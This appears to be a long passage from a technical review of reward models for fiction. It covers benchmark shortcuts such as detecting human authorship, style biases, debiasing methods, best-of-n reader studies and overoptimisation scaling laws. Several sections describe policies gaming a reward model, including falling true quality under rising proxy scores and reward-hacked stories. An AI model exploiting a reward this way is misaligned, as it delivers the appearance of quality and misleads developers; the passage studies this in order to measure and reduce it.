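Kurtosis is also a fragile measure, since one very long sentence can dominate it, and it is a poor guide to how good a reward model is. QRM came closest to the labelled winners on kurtosis but got only 14.9 per cent of StoryRMB's items right. ArmoRM was furthest from them and scored 49.7 per cent, the best result of any general reward model. Sentence length could also be a proxy for something else, such as the amount of dialogue.

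### What a detector of human writing would score

StoryRMB itself may reward the shortcut that ruined the first StoryReward. Imagine a program that recognises human writing perfectly but knows nothing about stories. It would get all 509 items with a human story right. On the 624 items with only machine stories it would have to guess, and would get about 156 right:

(509 + 156) / 1,133 = 58.7 per cent

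This calculation, which is not a published result, puts the imaginary detector slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro (56.8 per cent) and not far below StoryReward-Llama (61.4 per cent). An overall score of about 60 per cent on StoryRMB is therefore not enough to show that a model can judge stories.

Items with only machine-written stories and items that include a human-written story seem to test different abilities. The prompted scoring method in the StoryReward paper's appendix did very well on the first kind and poorly on the second. Combining it with the hypothetical detector would give an almost perfect score.

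| Judge | Items with a human story | Machine-only items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector, then guessing (calculated) | 100 | 25 | 58.7 |
| Prompted method | 54 | 94 | 76 |
| Perfect detector, then prompted method (calculated) | 100 | 94 | 96.7 |

Xia and colleagues break down the reward models' results by type of item only in a chart. Existing models did much worse when a human story was the right answer, which the researchers take as a sign that these models favour machine prose. StoryReward did well on those items but lagged on items with only machine stories. The researchers suggest that it still has difficulty picking the best of several similar, competent machine stories.

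StoryReward-Qwen got 75 per cent of all items right, so even with a perfect score on the human-story items, it must have got at least 55 per cent of the machine-only items right. If it did better on the human-story items than on the machine-only ones, its machine-only score was between 55 and 75 per cent, far below the prompted method's 94.

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes every candidate, so the ability to spot a human author is useless. The machine-only items resemble this setting, which makes the machine-only score the relevant one for choosing a reward model for best-of-n selection, although language models supplied many of those items' labels.

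### WQRM and an AI-text detector

The Writing Quality Benchmark comparison included Pangram, an AI-text detector, alongside WQRM. Pangram's scores give a rough estimate of how much detection alone can achieve. Its average was 9 points below WQRM's. When Synthetic Mirror is excluded, because detection alone is enough for a perfect score on it, Pangram averages 56.2 per cent and WQRM 67.9 per cent.

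Chakrabarty and colleagues report that Pangram was also near perfect on the *Art or Artifice* pairs that include a human story, and close to random wherever detection couldn't help. Half of that dataset's 72 pairs include a human story, and the other half are machine-only. Pangram scored 72.6 per cent overall, so if it got all 36 pairs with a human story right, it got about 45 per cent of the machine-only pairs right. WQRM scored 80.6 per cent overall, so it got at least 22 of the 36 machine-only pairs right, or 61 per cent, which could still be luck with so few pairs.

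The LAMP test pairs are more informative because every text in them started as a model's draft. On these pairs, WQRM beat Pangram by 16 points. But Pangram's result may understate how well detection could do here. Pangram is designed to classify texts as human or machine, and if it gives two drafts the same score, the benchmark breaks the tie at random. A detector that measured how much machine phrasing remained after an edit might get closer to WQRM.

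Chakrabarty's group also used the version of WQRM trained with 180 added human paragraphs to rate texts by people and by language models. Texts by award-winning writers had a median score of 8.9. When the language models were given only a 30-word prompt, their median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. The group take this as evidence that WQRM generalises to new texts.

WQRM could have produced that result by detecting machine authorship, because the added paragraphs taught it that purely human prose always scores at least 7.5. Some of those paragraphs also came from authors whose other work was in the test. Detection is a weaker explanation for a second comparison, in which newer models' median scores rose to about 7.0 when the prompts contained 150 to 200 words of detailed content. Machines still wrote those texts, so a program that only recognised machine authorship should not have scored them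 higher. The detailed prompts may have supplied some human phrasing, but the simplest explanation is that WQRM responds to specific content as well as to the author.

### Rewards for a particular model's style

A reward model can also learn to favour one language model's style over another's. This is a risk for StoryReward because models wrote both stories in about 62 per cent of its training pairs. In one group of those pairs, one story came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and the other from Qwen2.5-14B. Where the larger model's story was automatically preferred, a reward model could lower its loss just by recognising QwQ-32B's style.

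Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five general reward models for this kind of bias. Daniel Fein also led LitBench. The group used ten language models to measure style. For each response, they calculated how probable one language model found the text, per byte, and subtracted the median for the other nine:

style score for model m = log-probability per byte under m − median for the other nine models

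A high score means that the text is more typical of model m than of the others. The subtraction corrects for texts, such as short factual sentences, that are probable under every model. The group then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the reward across 4,800 responses from 24 language models to real users' requests.

| Reward model | Average strength over ten styles | Qwen2.5-7B's style | Style of its own base model |
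|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.10 | 0.18 | not measured |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Most of the correlations are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the rough share of the variation in reward associated with style, about 1 per cent for a correlation of 0.1 and 14 per cent for 0.37. But all five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, and none favoured text typical of its own base model as strongly. Fein and Lamparth's group think reward models may pick up styles common in their training data.

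Quality may also explain some of the correlation, because text to which Qwen2.5-7B assigns unusually high probability may be better text. The correlations remained when the group repeated the analysis with other correlation measures and other sets of models, but those checks don't rule out this explanation. Comparing responses that people had rated equally good would rule it out. The study covered chat rather than stories, so the size of the effect in a specialised reward model is unknown.

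### Following a style that the prompt asks for

Some preference for a style is harmless if the reward model drops it when the request calls for another style. *RMGAP* tests whether reward models do this. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same task, which differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote a separate prompt for each response, intended to make that response the best answer. In one item, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precision, while a long, chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

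Each of the four responses is the right answer to one of the four prompts, so a reward model that always favoured the same style would do no better than chance. If it ranked the four texts in the same order for every prompt, it would pick the best one 25 per cent of the time and get 50 per cent of pairs right.

The best model on writing pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, got 67.7 per cent of them right and picked the best of four 45.2 per cent of the time. The requested style therefore affects its choices, but its own preferences or other errors lead to the wrong choice in more than half of the best-of-four tests. Across all domains, the highest best-of-four score among 24 set-ups was 49.3 per cent, from Qwen3-235B as a prompted judge.

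Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning also changed how the models ranked responses. The Skywork model ranked all four responses in the same order under all three wordings in 58 per cent of cases. Qwen3-235B, when asked to rank the four together, did so in only 16 per cent.

No model in the test specialises in stories. Specialised models may well do worse, because their training pairs usually give only a premise and rarely include a reader's request for a different style. *RMGAP*'s texts and prompts are all machine-written, and real requests rarely specify a style as clearly as its prompts do.

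### Checking pairs for shortcuts

The easiest check is to look for shortcuts in the preference data before training. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for surface patterns that predict which answer was chosen. In a set of mathematics answers, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 22.7. In factual answers, section headings multiplied the odds by 2.8. In a set that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns reliably predicted the choice. That set may still contain shortcuts, because a search finds only the kinds of pattern it can express.

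A second check is to train a deliberately limited model on the pairs. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of answers tailored to individual users. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, following a user's stated criteria in one and avoiding them in the other. Ma's group then trained two simple classifiers on features that left out what the answers were about. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used five measures, including average sentence length and punctuation.

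The classifiers picked the chosen answer 61 to 65 per cent of the time, and the group conclude that style alone can't reliably separate the pairs. But LitBench's length rule achieved about 65 per cent before pruning, which its makers thought was too high. The result is reassuring for testing an existing reward model, which never saw these labels. Training a new reward model on such pairs, however, would favour learning the same style cues.

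Ma and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase every answer, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. If a reward model had relied on the original wording, its accuracy should have fallen. Across six reward models, accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points, which is within sampling error. The researchers' measure of word overlap between the two answers in a pair fell from 0.40 to 0.34, so the paraphrasing changed the wording.

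Paraphrase tests work well for answers to questions because the quality of an answer depends mostly on its meaning. With fiction, a drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because the paraphrase might have removed a shortcut the reward model relied on or weakened the prose that made readers prefer the story. Readers would need to compare the paraphrased stories too, so that the labels describe the texts the reward model scores.

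Matched pairs avoid this problem because the tester doesn't edit the texts. Each pair contains two stories by people or two by models, so a preference for human prose can't help the reward model. LitBench and Style Mimic contain only human texts, and *Beyond Correctness* uses only machine ones. A reward model that does well on both kinds of pair probably isn't relying on authorship. Pairs matched on one feature can still differ in others, as the length difference in WritingPreferenceBench shows.

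### Removing a known bias

Developers can try to remove a bias from the data, the trained model or the reward during policy training. Each method has reduced the bias it targeted in published tests, but most had side effects.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet changed the training data. They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model, then estimated how giving each training pair more or less weight would change the model's errors on RM-Bench. This benchmark presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing answers across these styles tests the reward model when style favours the right answer, favours the wrong one, or is the same for both.

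The group then chose weights for the training pairs that should make the model less accurate when style helps and more accurate when style misleads, and retrained it with those weights. In a second version, they set separate targets for each subject, such as code and chat. Scores are percentages correct. RewardBench 2 is a separate general benchmark.

| Training data | Style favours right answer | Same style | Style favours wrong answer | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
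|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted by subject | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The first version's accuracy rose 14.2 points where style misleads, fell 14.0 points where style helps, and fell slightly where the answers share a style. The method therefore made the model less dependent on style without making it better at judging content. This is still useful when a policy is learning to exploit the reward, because the policy will produce whatever style the reward model overvalues.

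The same weights also worked on smaller and larger models from the same family, and partly on a Llama model, which suggests that the bias comes mostly from the pairs. But reweighting can help only if some pairs break the link between the style and the label. In StoryReward's first version, every chosen story was written by a human, so no weighting could have separated human style from quality.

SteerRM, which Wang and colleagues use for comparison, instead changes the model by suppressing internal features linked to style, without retraining. It raised a Llama-based reward model's score by 10.3 points where style misleads and lowered it by 5.5 points where style helps.

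Fein and colleagues tried a simpler change to the model in *One Bias After Another*. They averaged a reward model's internal states over long answers and over short ones, and treated the difference as the direction in which the model represents length. They then removed that direction from every internal state before the model calculated its score:

new state = old state − (old state · p) p

Here p is the unit vector in the length direction, and the dot product measures how far the state points along it. In the DeBERTa model, this method cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3.

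Developers of the newer reward models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, but these models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Removing the length direction from them slightly raised the rewards of longer texts. Correcting one bias can evidently create the opposite bias, so developers need to test for both.

The group says a preference for particular models' styles resists this method because style is hard to separate from content. A simple classifier could separate internal states by length almost perfectly in most of the models. For style, it scored 0.66 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But removing a single direction lowered the style score to about 0.53 in four of the five models. It is unclear whether a slightly better version of the method could reduce style bias too.

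Correcting one bias can also create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The responses got shorter, as intended, but the model also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, neither of which happened without the penalty.

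The side effects appeared only after a policy had trained against the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test texts can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overshoots. They reviewed 30 published methods, and none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend applying the corrected reward model to at least two language models, through best-of-n selection or policy training, and measuring several possible biases in the resulting texts.

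For stories, this means checking more than the feature a developer set out to fix. Evening out StoryReward's preference for irregular sentences, for example, might lead it to select stories with more dialogue or more similes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) deals with this by adding new written penalties during training. Its penalties for creative writing include dialogue that sounds profound but is circular, and stories in which an entire society exists only as a metaphor for one emotion. The first was added at step 10 and the second at step 85, so new faults were still appearing late in training.

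### Telling a shortcut from a taste

Style is part of what makes writing good. Readers of fiction respond to rhythm and word choice, whereas a mathematical answer is correct with or without headings. LAMP's editors spent much of their effort on clichés and purple prose. If language models overuse certain phrases and readers dislike them, a reward model that gives those phrases lower scores is working as intended.

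A similar question comes up in detecting machine text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found formatting quirks that identified the author almost perfectly, and discusses whether a detector should use them. It concludes that there is a good case for using a quirk that appears in machine writing across many contexts. Any reliable clue is fair for a detector, which only has to identify the author, but the clues a reward model uses also have to matter to readers.

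Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if real quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. Preference pairs alone often can't show whether a feature is spurious. If every human story in the training data has both uneven sentences and a better plot, the labels would be the same whether readers cared about the sentences or the plot, and adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't change that.

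An experiment could test whether a reward model's preference is a shortcut or a correctly learned taste by changing one feature of the writing. For StoryReward, an editor could join and split sentences in a few hundred stories to make a version of each with more uneven sentence lengths, keeping the events and, as far as possible, the words the same. Readers and the reward model would then choose between the versions. If the model chose the uneven version 80 per cent of the time and readers chose it 50 per cent of the time, the model's preference would be a shortcut. If readers also chose it 80 per cent of the time, the model would have learned their taste correctly.

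If readers preferred the version with more varied sentence lengths 60 per cent of the time, and the reward model preferred it more often, the model would have exaggerated a real preference. This is probably common, and it matters most when someone keeps only the highest-scoring texts. Readers may like some variation in sentence length but tire of too much, while a reward model may keep giving higher scores as the variation becomes more extreme. Testing several degrees of variation would show where the model's scores diverge from readers' preferences.

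Whether a learned style preference is an error can also depend on the readers, as WQRM's contrasting results on LAMP and LM Arena suggest. Low scores for ornate prose could reflect editors' taste but be a mistake when the readers are ordinary chatbot users.

Chakrabarty and colleagues applied an expert's edits to each LAMP test paragraph one at a time and scored the text after each edit. WQRM's median score rose by about 0.2 points per edit, although its training data contained only unedited and fully edited versions. Because the expert made each edit to improve the paragraph, the rise suggests that WQRM's scores reflect the experts' taste. The researchers did not run a control in which a person rewords the same number of phrases without trying to improve them. If the score rose just as much in that control, WQRM would be rewarding human wording rather than better writing.

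## What readers think of the texts reward models select

The LitBench, StoryReward and WQRM studies each tested their reward model on newly written texts as well as on fixed pairs. A language model wrote many candidates, the reward model chose among them, and people judged the texts it chose. Readers preferred the selected texts in all three studies, though only slightly in LitBench.

| Reward model | Writing model | Candidates | Readers | Comparison | Result |
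|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench (8B) | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | 64 stories for each of 40 prompts | 46 crowd workers | highest-scoring story against lowest | highest preferred 56.4% of the time |
| StoryReward (8B) | Llama 3.1 70B | 16 stories for each of about 100 premises | annotators who ranked all 16 | its pick against another reward model's | better pick 63–75% of the time, worse 14–31% |
| WQRM (0.4B) | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B | 20 edits of each of 100 drafts | 9 professional writers | best edit, random edit and first draft | higher-scoring text preferred 66% of the time |

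Each study set up a different comparison, so these percentages don't show which reward model is best.

### Why selection is a stricter test

Selection exposes mistakes that barely affect static accuracy. Suppose one machine-written story in 16 ends with a contrived twist, and a reward model always scores such stories highest. A random pair contains exactly one such story about 12 per cent of the time, so the fault lowers static accuracy by at most 12 points. But a set of 16 contains at least one 64 per cent of the time, and the reward model then picks one of them.

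The candidates also resemble the texts a developer would need to choose between. Language models wrote all the candidates, so recognising human authorship doesn't help.

Evidence from outside fiction is mixed on how well static accuracy predicts best-of-n results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that its accuracy scores are a strong signal for best-of-n selection. Ma and colleagues compared reward models' rankings on three benchmarks of personalised answers with their rankings in best-of-n selection. The rank correlations were 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26, where 1 means identical rankings. The study appears to have used six reward models, too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero.

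### LitBench: highest score against lowest

Fein and colleagues had their 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model score 2,560 stories, then showed readers the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. The readers lived in the United States and Britain and earned $12 an hour through Prolific, a recruitment site for research participants. Between 10 and 13 readers judged each pair.

In the published version of the paper, readers chose the text the reward model ranked highest 56.4 per cent of the time and the text it ranked lowest 43.6 per cent of the time. The July 2025 version gives 57 and 41 per cent and does not explain the remaining 2 per cent.

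This is a weak result because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, compared with about 1.1 for two stories picked at random.

A developer who uses best-of-n selection wants to know how much readers prefer the top story to an average one. Suppose readers' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the log-odds of preferring one story to another rise linearly with the difference in their reward model scores. The 56.4 per cent preference then corresponds to log-odds of 0.26. An average story is about half as far from the top in score as the story in that comparison, which gives log-odds of 0.13, so readers would prefer the top story to an average one about 53 per cent of the time. For two random stories, they would agree with the reward model between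 51 and 52 per cent of the time.

Chance could also explain part of the result. The study collected between 400 and 520 judgments. If they were all independent, 56.4 per cent would be nearly three standard errors above 50 per cent. But they concern only 40 pairs, and readers will prefer the top story more often in some pairs than in others. If that preference typically varied by 15 points from pair to pair, the result would be about two standard errors above 50 per cent.

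A preference of 56 per cent looks less poor given how much readers disagree. General readers agree so little about literary prose that even a perfect judge might match their individual choices less than 64 per cent of the time. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked general readers to compare excerpts by AI and by human writers, the readers preferred the AI excerpts for quality in 50 to 62 per cent of trials, depending on the AI model, so 56 per cent is typical of such readers.

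The average could describe two situations. Readers might slightly prefer the top story in every pair, in which case the majority of 11 readers would choose it about two-thirds of the time. This would mean that the reward model had detected a real but small difference. Or readers might agree strongly within each pair but prefer the other story in about 44 per cent of pairs, which would mean that the reward model often picked the wrong story. The vote counts for each pair would show which is closer to the truth.

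The July 2025 version of LitBench also says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best LLM judge on the benchmark, performed at chance. It gives no percentage and doesn't explain whether Claude judged the reward model's pairs or chose its own best and worst stories. If Claude judged the same pairs, the comparison favoured the reward model, whose scores had determined which stories appeared. With so few pairs, a judge at 50 per cent would also be hard to distinguish from one at 56 per cent. The text of the published version omits this comparison.

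**Other machine-written texts.** The LitBench model's skill at predicting votes on human stories seems to carry over only weakly to machine-written texts. In an appendix to the published version, Fein and colleagues tested the model on the Writing Quality Benchmark. It scored 66.8 per cent on Style Mimic's human-written pairs, but only 47.8 per cent on LAMP's edited machine drafts and 53.8 per cent on LM Arena's chatbot answers.

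### StoryReward: best of 16

Xia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked all 16 by preference, and a senior annotator settled any differences. StoryReward and five general reward models then each picked a story, and the pick the annotators had ranked higher won.

| Version of StoryReward | Better pick than rival | Same pick | Worse pick than rival |
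|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68–75% | 3–11% | 14–26% |
| Llama | 63–75% | 3–9% | 20–31% |

The ranges cover the five rivals. The group summarises the result by saying that fewer than 30 per cent of the picks were worse, which is true in every comparison but one. With about 100 premises, even the narrowest lead, 65 wins to 31 losses, is more than three standard errors above zero.

The design has two advantages over LitBench's. The annotators ranked every story before any reward model made its choice, so they could not favour a particular model's pick. The final ranking also combines several people's opinions, which removes some of the individual disagreement that lowers LitBench's figure.

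But ranking 16 stories is hard. If the stories were as long as those in StoryRMB, annotators had to read about 48,000 words for each premise, and they probably ranked the middling stories unreliably. The paper doesn't report how often the first two annotators agreed.

The wins also depend on how good the rivals were. StoryReward's largest leads were over QRM, which had scored below chance on StoryRMB. A random pick would have been a useful baseline. A story ranked r-th out of 16 beats a random pick with probability (16 − r) / 16. If the rivals did only as well as random picks, the Qwen version's wins would put its picks between fourth and fifth place on average, compared with 8.5 for random picks. The better the rivals were, the higher the implied average place. The annotators' rankings would give the average place directly, but the paper reports only the head-to-head results.

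The comparison did not include an LLM judge. The group's own prompted scoring method might well have beaten StoryReward if it had been included, because all the stories were machine-written and the method had probably done much better than StoryReward on StoryRMB's machine-only items.

The group used that method as the grader in a second best-of-16 experiment. This time Llama 3.1 8B wrote the stories from prompts in EQ-Bench, a creative writing benchmark. StoryReward-Qwen's picks averaged 2.72 and StoryReward-Llama's 2.51, while the averages for the five general reward models' picks ranged from 2.24 to 2.36. The order supports the first experiment's result, but no reader judged these stories.

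### WQRM: best of 20 edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their reward model, WQRM, as part of an editing system. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on LAMP to find weak passages in a paragraph, rewrite them and insert the new versions. Each model wrote 50 drafts, covering fiction, non-fiction and product marketing, and then produced 20 edited versions of each draft. They discarded any edit that WQRM scored below the original.

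Nine writers recruited through leading MFA programmes then ranked sets of three texts: the first draft, a random surviving edit and the highest-scoring edit. Three writers ranked each set, giving 300 rankings in total.

| Text | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring edit | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

A text drops one place in rank for each comparison it loses, so an average rank of 1.58 means the highest-scoring edit lost an average of 0.58 of its two comparisons, or 29 per cent, and won about 71 per cent.

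Comparison with a random edit separates the effect of selection from the effect of editing. The random edit's average rank was 0.17 better than the draft's, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the best edit improved the average rank by another 0.51, which is almost certainly a real effect. The random edit had already passed WQRM's filter, so some of its small advantage over the draft may also come from selection.

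Across all pairs of texts, the writers preferred the one WQRM scored higher 66 per cent of the time. This figure is ambiguous on its own. Because the filter ensured that no edit scored below its draft, readers who always preferred an edit to the draft but chose between the two edits at random would have agreed with WQRM 83 per cent of the time. The average ranks are better evidence because they show that the writers distinguished the best edit from a random one.

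Agreement rose to 72.2 per cent when the scores differed by more than one point. A developer could therefore keep the original draft unless an edit scores at least one point higher.

In the example the group prints, a narrator hands a first novel to their father. WQRM gave the draft 3.30, the random edit 4.43 and the best edit 6.84, and the writers ranked them in the same order. The draft ends by comparing the father's belief to a compass. The best edit removes that comparison and ends with the narrator still hearing the father's voice. It is also shorter, at roughly 180 words instead of 270. The group doesn't report how well a simple rule would have done, such as always picking the shortest edit.

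The highest-scoring edit had the best average rank for both writing models and in all three kinds of writing. Its advantage was larger in fiction and for GPT-4o's drafts. Chakrabarty's group suggests this is because WQRM was trained mostly on fiction and on no text by Llama. The second reason is doubtful, because the original LAMP paper says that Llama 3.1 70B wrote a third of the drafts.

The readers had training similar to that of the writers whose LAMP edits were used to train WQRM, so the study is a fair test of whether WQRM had learned such writers' taste. Ordinary readers might well rank the texts differently, as WQRM's poor result on LM Arena suggests. The study also didn't compare WQRM with another judge, so it can't show whether an LLM judge would have picked better edits.

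### Newer writers and judges

The writing models in these studies all date from April 2025 or earlier. A newer model may have different faults from those WQRM learned to penalise. If the newer model's 16 attempts at a story are all competent, the best may be only slightly better than the rest. StoryReward seems to have trouble choosing between similar machine-written stories.

The judges are no newer, and the only LLM judge in the three comparisons was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a better study, a current model would write 16 stories per premise. A specialised reward model and a current LLM judge would each pick one, and one would be drawn at random. Readers would compare these stories without knowing how each was chosen. At the October 2026 prices in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, the LLM judge would cost tens of dollars for 100 premises,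 so most of the money would go on paying readers.

### How hard the reward models were pushed

The studies selected from at most 64 candidates, which puts only moderate pressure on a reward model. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected score of the winner rises slowly with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Winner's expected score, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 |
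| 20 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Best-of-16 selection takes the highest-scoring of 16 texts from a writing model that wasn't trained on the reward. If that model writes a strange but high-scoring story only once in 10,000 attempts, such a story will almost never be among the 16. Training the writing model on the reward can make such stories common, so a reward model that works well in best-of-16 selection may still be unsafe to train against.

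None of the studies had readers compare the texts a reward model picked from different numbers of candidates. If the model exaggerates a real preference, its pick from 64 stories could be worse than its pick from 16, despite the higher score. Having readers compare the picks from 4, 16, 64 and 1,000 candidates for the same prompts would show whether they keep preferring the higher-scoring texts.

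## Training a writing model against a specialised reward model

Unlike best-of-n selection, training changes the stories that a writing model, or policy, produces, so faults that the reward model scores highly can become common.

### The rise and fall of real quality

To detect over-optimisation, researchers need to know a text's real quality as well as its score, but paying people to judge every version of a policy would be too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the real quality. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, and optimised policies against these smaller models.

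They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence. This is the average, over texts the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each text has become. At a KL of 7.4, the policy's texts are typically about 1,600 times as probable as they were before training. With d as the square root of the KL, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n selection: true reward = d(α − βd)

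reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.5 in reinforcement learning:

| d | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

Quality peaks at d = 2.7, and by d = 7.4 the policy is no better than before training. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only that score has no reason to stop training.

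Best-of-n selection has a KL of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with the number of candidates, n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward is 0.90 with 16 candidates, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao's group chose the best-of-n formula after testing up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

Quality falls during training only if the reward model's error grows as the texts change. A stylistic shortcut can cause this. For example, if the reward model has learned to favour length, the policy can make its answers longer than readers want. Random noise alone can't explain the fall, because if half the variation in the scores is noise, about half of each apparent gain is still real and quality still improves.

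### How the size of the reward model and its data matter

Larger reward models were more robust in these experiments. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. In the example above, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their peak at almost the same KL. A KL penalty, which developers often add to keep a policy close to its starting point, had about the same effect on true reward as stopping early.

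More training data helped too, once the reward model had more than about 2,000 comparisons, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL the developer allows, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of the two sets the limit. The developer is stopping too early if K is well below ln M, and risks over-optimisation by training further if K is well above it.

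The group tested the data term of the formula with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The largest gain from selecting among up to 8,192 responses followed √ln M closely. Plain ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly.

Doubling LitBench's 43,827 pairs would raise the theory's upper limit on the achievable gain by only about 3 per cent if what the model learns from each pair applied to every prompt, and by about 7 per cent if it applied to one prompt in a thousand. These figures are rough guides for fiction, because Aouad and colleagues used general chat prompts and did not train a policy.

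Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. DPO learns directly from preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits DPO well, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall in quality and may have made it worse.

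### Online DPO step by step

Raychev and colleagues carried out the fullest study of this kind on stories, published in October 2026. Their gold model is the 32-billion-parameter judge they trained on LitBench's votes. Smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned from its labels and then trained Qwen3 writers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The training method was online DPO:

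1. The writer receives a prompt from r/WritingPrompts and writes two stories.
2. The judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the trainer drops the pair.
3. The preferred story becomes the chosen text and the other becomes the rejected one.
4. An update makes the chosen story more probable relative to the rejected one.
5. The updated writer receives new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

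The loss in step 4 has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−cm))

m = (change in log-probability of chosen story) − (change in log-probability of rejected story)

Both changes are measured relative to the original writer. The constant c, usually written β but unrelated to Gao's β, was 0.02 in most runs. At the start, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen story's log-probability rises by 10 and the rejected story's falls by 10, m is 20, cm is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. With a smaller c, the writer has to move further from the original before the loss levels off.

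In this study, moving further helped. With a verdict-only judge, reducing c from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the writer's best gold rating from 357 to 1,122, although the ratings did not rise at every step. The smallest c tested gave the best rating, so the best value could be even smaller.

Ordinary DPO reuses a fixed set of story pairs, while online DPO uses the reward model to evaluate new stories from the current version of the writing model. The reward model stays fixed, so as the writing model changes, its stories may look less and less like the human ones the reward model was trained on.

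Gao's group calculated how much retraining the reward model on fresh labels might help. In the example with β at 0.5, going to d = 5 in one run gives a true reward of 0.98. Covering the same distance in two equal stages, with a new reward model for the second, gives 2.71. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, which the group did not test.

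### Reasoning judges and verdict-only judges

Raychev's group trained each writer for about 460 steps, with 192 prompts per step, and sampled its stories every 10 steps. The gold judge compared these samples, and the group converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

If one writer leads another by 100 points, the gold judge prefers its stories about 64 per cent of the time. Ratings are comparable only within the same set of comparisons. For example, a 4-billion-parameter writer trained by a verdict-only judge of the same size peaks at 961 in one set and 1,488 in another.

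Training against the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated writing model in seven of eight settings, even though the reasoning judges had agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed pairs at every size.

| Writer | Judge | Verdict-only lead at peak, in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
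| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

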